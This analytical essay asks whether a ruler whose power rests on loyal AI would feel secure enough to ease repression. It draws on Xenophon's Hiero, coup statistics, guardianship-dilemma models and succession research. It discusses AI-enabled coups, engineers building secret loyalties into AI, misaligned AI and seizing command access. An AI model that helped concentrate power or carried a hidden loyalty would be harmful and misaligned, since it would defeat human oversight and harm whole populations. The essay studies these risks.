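# Would Rulers Ever Feel Secure in Power Guaranteed by AI?

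## The claim that secure power would end the need for repression

A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, police who will make arrests and officials who will collect taxes, and any of these people can refuse, leak or change sides. Such rulers have jailed, exiled and killed many people they suspected of wanting to remove them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might let a ruler depend on nobody. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of that danger, starts from the case in which AI reliably does what its operators want. Such AI would gradually replace the people a state needs, which could make states more stable and more totalitarian than any before them.

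AI-guaranteed power is rule enforced by obedient AI systems, so it does not depend on the cooperation of soldiers, police or officials. No government has it, so any claim about its effects is an inference from history or psychology.

Some writers hope that AI-guaranteed power, however unjust, might be milder than past dictatorships. If rulers are cruel mostly to stay in power, they reason, a ruler whom nobody can remove has little reason to be cruel. But this holds only if the ruler also feels safe.

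### Two kinds of security, two kinds of ruler

A ruler's objective security is how unlikely he is to be overthrown or killed, and his felt security is how unlikely he believes that to be. Either can exist without the other. A president who sleeps soundly on Thursday night, when his guard commander has agreed to let rebels into the palace on Friday, has plenty of felt security and almost no objective security. A ruler whose guards are all loyal and against whom nobody is plotting, but who changes bedrooms every night and makes a servant taste his food, is objectively secure but doesn't feel secure.

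Whether secure power would end repression also depends on how much of the world the ruler controls. A national ruler whose AI has made revolt hopeless may still have neighbours with AI of their own. They can spy on him, sabotage the data centres that run his AI, arm an exile or bribe a minister. He then has reason to look for their agents at home and can suspect any of his subjects, so repression may continue. A ruler of the whole world would not have this reason for repression, because there would be no foreign states.

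### The argument step by step

In its simplest form the hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers repress people mainly in order to stay in power.
2. Loyal AI guarantees that the ruler stays in power.
3. So a ruler with loyal AI loses the main motive for repression, and most repression stops.

The first premise is that most repression is threat-driven, meaning that rulers carry it out to prevent or deter challenges to themselves. The argument can allow that rulers also repress out of ideology, greed or cruelty. The second premise is that engineers can build AI that is strong enough to protect a ruler and loyal to him.

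Davidson (2025) briefly makes a version of this argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note on whether it would be worse for a human or an AI system to seize control of the world. He leans towards thinking the human would be worse, partly because people vary enormously in how moral they are, and someone who would seize power for himself and a small group is more likely than most to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). But he concedes that such people often behave badly to get something else they want, and that someone who already leads the world, with superb technology and material abundance, has "less instrumental reason to mess others around". Davidson adds that such a person might therefore act more morally after cementing his power.

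Davidson's claim is only about what "might" happen, in a note that the publisher describes as rough and released for feedback, and he immediately adds that humans are more likely than AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. The world leader he imagines is also free of both insecurity and want. Abundance would remove a motive for plunder whether or not the leader felt safe. The argument about fear also requires the leader to believe he is safe, and Davidson does not discuss whether the leader would.

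### The longer version: security as a moral influence

Writers on AI safety debated a more ambitious version of this claim in 2026. Its defender claimed that secure power would remove the ruler's reasons to do harm and, over time, make him a better person.

The argument is that most people, including most powerful people, wish others somewhat more good than ill. They look after their children and pets, and few of them torment anyone for its own sake. But how people behave depends heavily on the situation they think they are in, and over the years their character changes to match. Competing for power under threat of death makes people harder and more suspicious, while someone with nothing left to fear or compete for could be expected to become gentler and more trusting, because defensive habits would no longer be useful.

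The argument then gives two ways that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would lead a ruler to treat his subjects better. First, he would give up almost nothing by being kind. A tsarist landowner who released his serfs lost most of his income, whereas a ruler with such an AI could make his subjects rich just by asking for it, so even a faint preference for their welfare would be enough. Second, the AI would give him honest and competent advice. Dictators have done enormous harm through bad information as well as through malice. In 1959 the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries in one year, and met the target by slaughtering breeding stock and dairy cows, which wrecked the region's farming. A ruler who could get a true answer to any question would avoid such disasters, and might also learn which people he had wrongly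 taken for enemies.

The defender put the odds of good or very good results at 90 to 99 per cent if one person gained and kept control of superintelligent AI, and the odds of a horrible result at 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because that person might be a true sadist. The defender offered these figures as guesses, and nobody has the data to calculate better ones. They refer to the long run, and the defender allowed that the transition before then could be bad and might last for years, decades or even centuries.

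That allowance for a transition is larger than it looks. The improvement is supposed to come from security, so it cannot properly begin until the ruler feels secure. If he remains afraid, the transition continues for everyone living under him.

Rulers with great power have often been monstrous, which seems to count against the claim. The defender answered that no past ruler was ever secure. All of them could lose power, many could lose their lives and families too, and all of them grew old. On this view, their cruelty only shows how people behave when they are frightened and in danger. This answer has some force, but it also excludes evidence for the theory. If Stalin does not count against it because he was never safe, gentle kings do not count in its favour either. History can still offer a weaker test of whether rulers became less suspicious as their control grew firmer.

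### The opposing case

The critic in the debate held that the size of the power gap explains abuse better than the ruler's insecurity does. The main example was Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians tolerably while presiding over atrocities in the Congo. His temperament was the same in both places, but the Congolese had much less power to resist him. AI-guaranteed power would widen the gap between ruler and subjects further than ever before.

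The comparison is a good one because it holds the ruler constant, but other things differed. Leopold wanted rubber and used forced labour to get it, whereas a ruler whose machines produce everything would not need his subjects' labour. The critic replied that people whom a ruler does not need can fare just as badly, citing the early United States, which had little use for the labour of Native Americans and drove them off their land because it wanted the land. Neither case was driven mainly by a ruler's fear of losing power. Greed explains both at least as well as the power gap does, and it is uncertain how much greed would survive real abundance.

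Other objections do not depend on scarcity. A ruler with strong religious or ideological views would be free to impose them on everybody, and he might sincerely regard this as a kindness. He also might not keep an honest adviser. Rulers have usually preferred agreement to correction, and one who can specify his AI's character can make it a flatterer. In its company, he could gradually come to think of other people as less important or less real. The defender expected the ruler to be reluctant to ask openly for flattery, because he would know he had asked for it. That may be true of some people, but it is a weak basis for the defender's whole account of how rulers would improve morally.

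The two sides nearly agreed about competition. The critic argued that if several AI-backed rulers competed, those who spent resources on ordinary people would lose to those who did not. The defender also thought that rivalry brings back the old dangers, and built the optimistic case around a single ruler whose AI has no rival. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for a world ruler and, by its own reasoning, much weaker for a national one.

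The defender made this unattractive case because he or she feared the alternative. If very many people controlled AI that could invent weapons or build still stronger AI, the most vicious of them might strike first, and preventing this could take surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power anyway. The critic answered that defences improve along with weapons, and that widely available AI would give ordinary people some means of resisting the powerful. Both would rather that nobody built AI to obey one person or a few. But for anyone who regards a single ruler as the lesser evil, it matters a good deal whether that ruler would feel secure enough to ease repression.

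### The missing step

The argument has a gap between its second premise and its conclusion because it doesn't distinguish objective security from felt security. Loyal AI provides objective security, but a ruler's motive for threat-driven repression depends on felt security, since he acts on the danger he believes he faces.

A ruler's motive to repress threats depends on how secure he believes he is, which may differ from how secure he actually is. If the AI is perfectly loyal but he cannot satisfy himself that it is, he has the same reason as any earlier dictator to strike at people who might be working against him, even though his position is safe. A ruler who completely trusts a disloyal AI is in great danger but sees no need to harm anyone to protect his power.

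The belief also does not need to be strong. A frightened person weighs roughly the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. A ruler who expects to lose everything along with his office may find a one per cent chance of overthrow intolerable, even if it used to be ten per cent. A ruler who could expect centuries of life and limitless wealth would have more to lose than any king before him.

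The ruler could ask his AI whether he is safe. If it is honest and far better informed than he is, its reassurance should be more reliable than any spy's. But he can rely on it only as far as he already trusts the AI, since a disloyal AI would reassure him too. Somebody might have built a secret loyalty into it, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. People in no physical danger can also remain anxious. None of this proves that an AI-protected ruler would stay afraid. But the hopeful argument depends on a further premise, that a ruler who is objectively secure would in time feel secure, and neither Davidson's short version nor the longer one establishes it.

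### A tyrant's own account: Xenophon's *Hiero*

Xenophon's *Hiero* is one of the oldest treatments of the ruler who has guards but no peace of mind. Xenophon (died 354 BC), a pupil of Socrates, set this imaginary conversation in about 474 BC. The poet Simonides is visiting Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, and asks him how a tyrant's life compares with a private citizen's. Simonides assumes that a tyrant has more pleasure and less pain. Hiero replies that a tyrant has less pleasure and more pain, and much of his explanation concerns fear.

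Xenophon's Hiero cannot travel to see the great festivals, because he would be at the mercy of the crowd there and might lose his throne while he was away. He is no safer at home. He says that tyrants have been killed by their children, brothers, wives and closest companions, and that they suspect even their food and drink. Cities put up statues to tyrants' killers, though they would shun the murderer of a private person.

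Xenophon's Hiero dreads being without guards, but he also describes having "to fear the very men who guard you". Simonides objects that soldiers on campaign lie close to the enemy, post sentries, and sleep well enough. Hiero replies that an army's sentries are subject to the law, so they do their duty out of fear for themselves. A tyrant's guards work for wages, and they could make more in a moment by killing him than in years of protecting him.

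Hiero's complaint is an early statement of what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, the problem that guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow him. AI would answer half of the complaint, because a machine draws no wages and no rival can bribe it to change sides. The other half, about who watches the sentries, is harder to answer. An army could rely on laws that existed apart from the sentries, but a ruler protected by AI would have to rely on the engineers who built and inspect it, on another AI, or on his own judgement of a system that may be far cleverer than he is.

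Xenophon's Hiero also describes how fear turns into repression. He says that tyrants can recognise good men as well as anyone can, but fear them because the brave may strike a blow for freedom, the wise may plot, and the people may want the upright as leaders. So tyrants get rid of such men for being capable of opposition, even if they have done nothing, and have only the unjust, the vicious and the servile left to employ.

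Hiero regards all his subjects as enemies, but he cannot kill or imprison them all, or he would have nobody left to rule. Xenophon has him compare a citizen he fears to a fine horse that might kill its owner, who is unwilling either to destroy it or to ride it. Hiero spares people partly because they are useful to him. AI that could replace them would remove that restraint along with some of the danger, which is a problem for the claim that secure power would end the need for repression.

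In Xenophon's text, Simonides advises Hiero to make himself safe by benefiting his subjects. Hiero asks whether a popular ruler could dismiss his mercenaries. Simonides says no, because some people grow more unruly the more they get, but the mercenaries should protect farms and citizens as well as the palace, so that people would gladly pay for them. Hiero should also spend his own money on the city and compete with other heads of state over whose city is the most prosperous. If he does this, Simonides promises, his subjects will love him, he will be able to go wherever he likes, and others will worry about his safety for him.

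Readers can dispute how seriously to take this promise. Meier's dissertation on the dialogue, *Ancient thoughts on tyranny*, argues that Simonides is manipulating Hiero, playing on his love of victory and gain to bring about ends that the poet wants. On that reading, Simonides promises safety to win Hiero over, whether or not the promise is true. The dialogue is also an invented conversation, and it never shows whether the advice worked.

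Even so, the advice points to a distinction that the modern argument overlooks. Simonides wants to make Hiero safe by removing other people's motive to harm him, whereas AI-guaranteed power would remove their means. A ruler who has removed the motive can see some signs of this in how people treat him, though he may doubt that they are sincere. If he has removed only the means, he may live among people who hate him as much as ever, and his peace of mind depends entirely on the AI. Hiero also has a selfish reason to take the advice, because he needs his subjects' goodwill. A ruler protected by AI would no longer need it, though he could be generous on a scale that Hiero could not imagine.

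### What might keep such a ruler afraid

A ruler whose power is guaranteed by AI could remain afraid for four reasons. Lieutenants who operate the AI or guard its hardware might try to take over command access, which is the authority, credentials and physical means to give the AI orders, retrain it or switch it off. Heirs and relatives may stand to gain from the ruler's early death or removal, as Hiero knew. The AI itself might have a secret loyalty or be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or masters never intended. Finally, the ruler may have a suspicious temperament, which perhaps helped him win power and which no amount of protection would settle.

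Fear is only one motive for repression. Davidson names sadism and revenge among the reasons a human takeover could be especially bad, and the critic in the 2026 debate treated ideology as a major source of the danger. A ruler who felt entirely safe could still persecute people for any of these reasons. Fear also need not lead to repression, since a fearful ruler might secure the data centre and leave the population alone.

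## Which human threats AI enforcers would remove, and which would stay

### How autocrats have fallen

Most dictators who have lost power against their will since the Second World War lost it to people inside their own regimes. For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and left it by non-constitutional means. He excluded leaders who died naturally. He also excluded those who left through a set procedure, such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, because they may have consented to leave. Of the 316 leaders who remained, he could clearly establish how 303 fell.

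| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups d'état, but he uses the term more broadly than most people do, for any forced removal by someone in the ruler's inner circle, the government or the security forces. For example, army officers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966, while Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964 to a party colleague, Leonid Brezhnev. Coups are still the largest category if one excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, who may have been easier to overthrow.

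Counts with narrower definitions are smaller. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports only about 145 irregular exits in the Archigos dataset for 1945 to 2015, but coups make up more than half of those too.

Svolik's percentages are shares of the leaders who fell, so they don't give a dictator's chance of falling. They also separate events that can be hard to separate in practice. His main example of a popular uprising is Romania in December 1989, when a crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceauşescu at a rally his own government had called. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. The crowd brought him down, but only after the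 soldiers had stopped obeying him. An essay in a Saylor Academy course, covering forty such "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, describes the military as the final judge of whether a regime survives nonviolent mass protest.

Svolik describes a few dictators who escaped the usual danger from insiders by taking power from their allies bit by bit until the allies could no longer credibly threaten them. None of them fell to his inner circle. Foreign troops brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Svolik thinks such careers are rare, because a dictator must get away with several grabs for power in a row while his allies can still remove him.

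### The guardianship dilemma as a model

Insiders are dangerous because a ruler has to arm some of them, which is the guardianship dilemma that troubled Xenophon's Hiero. Svolik adds that indispensable soldiers often use their position to demand money, privileges and influence over policy. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had ousted his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped. But a ruler who faces large and violent opposition may have to depend on soldiers.

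McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, modeled the problem as a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses which social group the general comes from, how competent he is and how many resources the army gets. The general then decides whether to stage a coup. Whoever is in charge after that has to defeat an outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion.

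The general's social group matters because some groups do better than others under the existing order and so have less reason to overturn it. Milton Obote, a ruler of Uganda who came from the north, had more reason to trust northern officers than southern ones. McMahon and Slantchev write *b* for the benefit a loyal general gets, on a scale where 0 means getting nothing (for instance, because he is dead or in prison) and 1 means ruling the country. A general who attempts a coup also loses an amount *c*, whether or not it succeeds.

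The army's fighting strength is its competence multiplied by its resources. If we call that strength *s*, give the ruler's own guard a strength of 1 and call the strength of the outside threat *T*, then each side's chance of winning a fight is its own strength divided by the total strength of both. A loyal general has to win one fight, against the outside threat, so his expected payoff is:

*b* × *s* / (*s* + *T*)

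A disloyal general has to beat the guard and then the outside threat as well:

[*s* / (*s* + 1)] × [*s* / (*s* + *T*)] − *c*

He stays loyal if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which happens when:

*T* ≥ (*s* / *c*) × [*s* / (*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

A large enough outside threat keeps the general loyal. Suppose the army is four times as strong as the guard, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. If the outside threat has a strength of 1, loyalty is worth 0.40 to the general and a coup is worth 0.54, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 12, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so he stays loyal. The tipping point is a threat of strength 8. The general loses the same amount by staging a coup in both cases, but a strong enemy would probably take whatever he gained from it.

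McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a serious threat can let a ruler build up his army safely, though many scholars had assumed that this is when he is most at risk of a coup. In their model, coups never happen if the ruler knows how large the threat is. He appoints the most competent general he can find from a privileged group, and if that isn't enough, he keeps the army too weak to rebel, even if this leaves it too weak to fight off the enemy.

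Coups return when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, which is likely, since assessing threats is part of a general's job. A ruler who expects a large threat will fund the army generously. If the threat is actually small, the general can see that nothing would stop him from enjoying power once he had taken it. If the ruler instead expects a small threat and funds the army less, he is safe from his general but badly exposed if the threat turns out to be large.

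McMahon and Slantchev say their model is not a general model of coups. It leaves out how plotters find each other and how they keep their plans secret. Both matter a great deal once AI replaces the army.

### Soldiers who stand aside

Ceauşescu fell after his army stopped defending him against an uprising. Paine (2022) builds on such cases in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, where the military can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by failing to defend the ruler against an uprising or rebellion.

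Paine argues that a dictator should fear a competent army mainly because he can't rely on it against outsiders, even if its officers would never plot a coup. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact because the new rulers want an army too, so their officers have little motive to risk anything for the old ruler. Paine finds one important exception: when a radical movement threatens everyone in the ruling elite, officers who expect to fall with the ruler have good reason to fight for him.

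Paine's argument limits how much McMahon and Slantchev's result can reassure a ruler. In their game, a grave threat makes the general loyal because he has to defeat it to keep anything. If he can make a deal with the other side instead, a grave threat no longer guarantees his loyalty, which then depends on how the other side would treat him.

### Dictators and their viziers

Rulers depend on deputies as well as generals. Egorov and Sonin (2011) modelled a dictator who needs a deputy, or vizier, to deal with his enemies. In McMahon and Slantchev's account of the model, a competent vizier is better at judging how strong an enemy is, and so has more opportunity to profit by betraying the ruler and leaving the enemy alone. A less competent vizier is more likely to be loyal and costs less to keep loyal. The dictator therefore gives up some competence, but he doesn't hire a complete fool, who would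 waste resources on enemies who posed no danger.

This trade-off between loyalty and competence fits the common impression that dictators surround themselves with mediocrities. One of the model's two creators later called it a "toy model" in his 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*. He thought it illustrated recent events well, but said such models are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

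McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers should choose incompetent deputies. A skilled officer makes better use of each gun, and skill costs the ruler nothing, while guns cost money. They argue that a ruler would do better to hire the most competent person available and give him fewer resources. An incompetent deputy might also lose to the enemy, and the money saved on his loyalty would not make up for the defeat. In both models, ability is dangerous in someone who might want the throne, but they differ on whether the ruler should limit that person's ability or his resources.

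The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues have been working on a newer model of dictators and their right-hand men. Its peculiar feature, according to Gehlbach, is that the agent can try to become the principal, meaning that the deputy can try to replace the dictator through a palace or military coup. This danger is small in most other jobs, since a cashier who steals from the till does not become the owner of the shop.

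### Replacing the soldiers with AI

An AI that reliably wanted only what the ruler wanted would never try to take his place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use this idea in *AGI and Lock-in* to argue that future institutions could last far longer than any state has so far. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

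Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that past rebellions have succeeded in two ways, and argue that AI could prevent both. Sometimes essential supporters of the state, such as the army, launched a coup or allowed one they could have stopped. At other times the rebels were strong enough to win even though the state's supporters consistently opposed them.

If AI systems that share the regime's goals do all its critical work, the regime no longer depends on human supporters who could defect. This would remove the threat of a coup and the threat Paine describes, an army that stands aside. Rebels would have to win by force, and the regime could make that hopeless by building loyal AI systems that far outnumber all humans and all disloyal AI. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power of similar strength.

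Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that engineers can give AI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Their claim about defeating every rival also assumes that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily. A national ruler would have much less protection against foreign intervention, which caused 16 of the falls in Svolik's data.

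They are also writing about institutions, whereas a ruler is a person. An institution can store copies of its AI systems in many places and carry on after losing several of them, but a ruler has only one body. If someone poisoned him, the AI could preserve the institution by continuing to enforce his laws perfectly, but that would be no use to him.

By their definition, an institution can be stable "in the face of everything but" the decisions of certain people. AI-guaranteed power is stable in this way, because its makers designed the AI to change course whenever the ruler tells it to. This also leaves him vulnerable to anyone who can give the AI orders in his place or change whose orders it follows.

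### What happens to the models when loyalty is built in

McMahon and Slantchev's game assumes that every general would take power if success were certain. That assumption would not hold for an AI general with built-in loyalty. The ruler would not need to recruit it from a favoured group, pay it or keep it weak. Its superior knowledge of the threat would help him, because it would tell him what it knew. The vizier's trade-off between competence and loyalty would also disappear, since a brilliant AI deputy would be no more likely to betray him than a stupid one.

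But the game still applies to any human who might take over the AI, and rebelling would be worthwhile for him at a lower chance of success. A general facing a strong enemy has to consider whether he would keep power after a coup. With the figures used earlier and a threat of strength 12, a coup is worthwhile only if his chance of beating the guard is above 90 per cent. Someone who seizes an AI far stronger than any enemy will almost certainly keep power, so he can ignore the outside threat. He gains by rebelling whenever his chance of success is above *b* + *c*, which is 60 per cent with the same figures. AI would remove the general, but it would also remove the fear of outside enemies that helped to keep generals loyal. That fear would still restrain a ruler's lieutenants to some extent if his neighbours had powerful AI of their own, but a world ruler would lose this protection entirely.

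The ruler could respond by making loyalty more rewarding. If *b* and *c* add up to 1 or more, nobody gains by rebelling, even if success is certain. A ruler with immense wealth could give his lieutenants almost anything except his own position, and many people would probably be content with that. But he also has to persuade them that the rewards will last. Svolik emphasises that dictatorships have no independent authority to enforce agreements between a ruler and his allies, and that allies can deter a dictator from grabbing their share only by threatening to replace him. Lieutenants who can no longer threaten him keep their rewards only as long as he allows. If they suspect that he is about to remove them, they may expect almost no benefit from loyalty.

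AI might be the missing enforcer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give them the force to uphold it. Co-rulers could guarantee each other's positions this way, which would make them less dangerous to one another. But the AI would then serve the agreement, and no single ruler could order it to do whatever he liked.

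Paine's model also applies to the staff who look after the AI. A skilled chip engineer is like a competent army because any new ruler would want to employ him. He may have no wish to attack the current ruler but also see no reason to take risks to protect him. If rebels got into a data centre, the engineer could do nothing and keep his job.

A ruler would still face the vizier's trade-off when choosing people to check the AI. An engineer good enough to find a secret loyalty is probably good enough to insert one, while a mediocre engineer is safer but would miss one that somebody else had hidden. McMahon and Slantchev's advice to limit the deputy's means rather than his ability looks better here. The ruler could hire excellent engineers and let each of them see or alter only a small part of the system, though this would make it harder for any of them to notice a problem that involved several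 parts.

### The people who remain dangerous

A ruler with AI soldiers, police and officials would still depend on some humans, at least in the early years.

| People | Why the ruler needs them | What they could do to him |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who train and update the AI | To repair and improve it | Change whom it obeys, or build in a secret loyalty |
| Other holders of command access | He sleeps, falls ill and cannot give every order himself | Give orders in his name, or lock him out |
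| Data-centre staff | To maintain power, cooling and machines | Switch the AI off, or let an intruder in |
| Chip designers and makers | To replace old or broken hardware | Tamper with chips before delivery |
| Co-rulers from the seizure of power | They helped him to win, and may never have given up their share of control | Claim command for themselves, or side with a rival |
| Bodyguards and doctors | To protect and treat him | Kill or disable him without touching the AI |

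These people are not equally dangerous. Someone who can only switch the AI off can leave the ruler unprotected for a while, but needs allies who are ready to act. Someone who can retrain it needs no allies, because he can turn the whole army against the ruler. An operator who can only give orders falls in between. If the AI's makers have trained it to refuse any order that would harm or replace the ruler, an operator can still misuse it in many smaller ways but can't use it to take over.

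Co-rulers have the strongest claim to the ruler's power. They may believe they won it together with him, and they probably know how the AI system works and who has access to it. The threat they pose also depends on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys whoever holds a certain office, colleagues who vote the ruler out of that office also take the AI from him. Brezhnev would have inherited such an AI from Khrushchev without a fight. If it obeys one named man, a vote won't take it from him, and his colleagues would have to alter the AI or kill him.

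Bodyguards and doctors are a much older threat, and any ruler with a human cook would recognize Hiero's worries about his food and drink. Machines could screen a ruler's meals and monitor his surgeon. Killing the ruler doesn't give the killer command of the AI, so the danger of assassination depends heavily on who would command it next.

### From 500,000 soldiers to 200 people

Suppose a ruler replaces his army of 500,000 with AI that 200 people can command. He now has one person to worry about for every 2,500 who used to bear arms for him.

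Suppose also that each person has a one in a thousand chance of turning traitor in any given year, independently of the others. The army would then produce about 500 new traitors a year, but the ruler could ignore most of them because a lone soldier who rebels achieves very little. The group of 200 would produce only one traitor every five years on average. But if any one of the 200 could take over the AI alone, the ruler would face about an 18 per cent chance of at least one such traitor in a given year, and about an 86 per cent chance over ten years.

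The design of the system can make a large difference to this figure. If only ten of the 200 can alter the AI's loyalties, the yearly figure drops to about 1 per cent. If all 200 can do so, but only when three of them agree, the chance that three or more turn traitor in the same year is roughly one in 900.

These figures all depend on an invented rate of treachery, and their least realistic assumption is that people turn traitor independently. Conspirators recruit one another, and a rumour that the ruler meant to dismiss half of the 200 might turn dozens of them against him in a week. But traitors don't always succeed, and AI could watch 200 people far more closely than any secret police could watch an army. The old army's payroll would also be enough to pay each of them the wages of 2,500 soldiers.

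The comparison also exaggerates how many people the ruler had to fear before. A dictator worries about the generals, the commander of the palace guard and the head of the secret police, perhaps a few hundred officers in all, but not about each conscript. The number of people who could personally bring him down might therefore hardly change when AI replaces his human enforcers.

AI enforcers would change how much help plotters need. A general who plans a coup has to get other people to join in or stay out of the way, and any of them may report him. McMahon and Slantchev note that plotters find it hard to prepare in secret, may be tempted to back out, and need to win over or neutralise units that know nothing of the plan. They suggest that very large and complex armies may be harder to turn against a ruler for this reason, which might help explain why those of the Soviet Union, North Korea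 and China stayed out of politics. Gallopin's research, which appears in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, finds that soldiers' decisions to defect depend on what they expect of each other and on signals within the military. Gallopin warns against treating defection mainly as a result of old and widespread grievances. A ruler can survive for years at the head of an army that dislikes him, as long as each soldier expects the others to obey.

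AI removes this protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that leaders who replaced human personnel with AI loyal only to themselves would no longer need human supporters for a coup, so a very small group or even one person could seize power. A coup against whoever had seized power this way would not need human supporters either, so an engineer who gained control of the AI would not have to persuade any military officers to join.

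The ruler would have fewer people to fear, or at least no more than before, but better reason to fear some of them. Whether his total danger rose or fell would depend mostly on how many people could act alone. Requiring several people to agree is the obvious safeguard, but if the ruler also needs their agreement, they can block him, and he again depends on their cooperation. If he alone is exempt, anyone who can impersonate him can also bypass the rule.

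### Whether machines could do these jobs as well

The 200 might be only a temporary problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could do every task an institution needs to survive, and their definition of AGI leaves no obvious exceptions. AI systems could retrain and inspect other AI systems. Robots could run the data centres and chip factories, guard the ruler and perform surgery on him. He would then be the only human with command access.

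This reply is strong if AI can become that capable, and it is hard to name any job in the table that humans would always have to do. It is weaker for the ruler's first years or decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AI with the features needed for highly stable institutions could take longer to develop than AGI itself. They suggest that an institution might begin with enough stability for a few decades and gradually add more. Until that process is complete, some people can still overthrow the ruler.

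Those people would also know that they would soon lose their importance. By Svolik's reasoning, allies are safe from a dictator only while they can threaten him, and full automation would end that threat for good. An engineer training his own replacement may decide that this year is his last chance to act. The ruler can work this out too, so both sides may be most nervous shortly before the last human leaves. Dismissing the engineer and cancelling his passwords may not end the danger, because any secret loyalty he has already built into the AI will stay until somebody finds it.

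A ruler who alone can command the AI faces other problems. Anyone who can drug, threaten or convincingly impersonate him can command everything he commands. If he has a stroke, nobody can give the AI new orders. He could leave it standing instructions for that case, but he might be reluctant to let it decide when he is too ill to rule. Otherwise he must give somebody else access, and that person would gain command of the AI once the ruler could no longer use it.

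## Heirs, relatives and the transfer of command over the AI

A ruler who chooses someone to command the AI after his death gives that person a reason to want him dead. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) adds that an heir's position tends to bring him influence and followers, so he gains the means to seize power as well as the motive.

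Having no heir is dangerous too. A dictator's supporters stay loyal because he shares the spoils with them, and they want that to continue after he dies. If nobody knows who will succeed him, they expect a fight in which the winner gets rid of the losers. Each has reason to prepare for that fight while the dictator is alive, and perhaps to start it, because others may rally to whoever moves first.

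Rulers are right to expect trouble over succession. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes research on 28 European states over 800 years. The research examined monarchs' natural deaths, because political crises are unlikely to cause deaths from illness. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but such wars became much rarer when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

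The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits the throne, reduces both dangers. Supporters know whom to back, and a son is young enough to wait, whereas a brother close to the ruler's age may never reign if he waits.

A rough calculation shows how much age matters. Suppose a ruler has *R* years left to live, his heir is *g* years younger, and both will die at the same age. If the heir waits, he reigns for *g* years. If he strikes now and succeeds, he reigns for *g* + *R* years, and if he fails he gets nothing. Striking gives him more years in power, on average, only if his chance of success is above:

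*g* / (*g* + *R*)

If the ruler has 20 years left, an heir 22 years younger gains by trying to overthrow him only if the chance of success is above 52 per cent. For an heir ten years younger, the threshold is 33 per cent. Real heirs may also love the ruler, fear for their own lives or doubt that he will keep his promise to them.

### Did succession rules protect kings?

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, in which nobles usually chose a king from the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which a ruler's eldest brother inherited before the ruler's sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

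| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in a reign, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75 per cent lower risk of being deposed than an elected monarch. The risk was still 63 per cent lower after Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

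Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture on their nobles, so the rule was a result of their safety rather than its cause. Kokkonen and Sundell tried to address this by comparing each state only with itself at other times. In that comparison, the risk was 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. But only 12 states changed their rules, and a king strong enough to change the succession may also have brought his nobles under control in other ways during the same years.

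They also found that monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to lose the throne by force as those whose sons did. This figure is less reliable, because a coup can determine who succeeds. Still, the danger was greatest under agnatic seniority, which always provided an heir but usually one close to the ruler in age. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear successor than with one of about his own age.

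Relatives could also protect a king. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study of 27 European monarchies, found that kings with larger families were less likely to lose their thrones. Female relatives reduced the risk from inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly reduced the risk from outside it. A king needed brothers and cousins to help him against his nobles. A ruler with AI soldiers would not need that help, but his male relatives could still want his place.

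### Heirs in modern dictatorships

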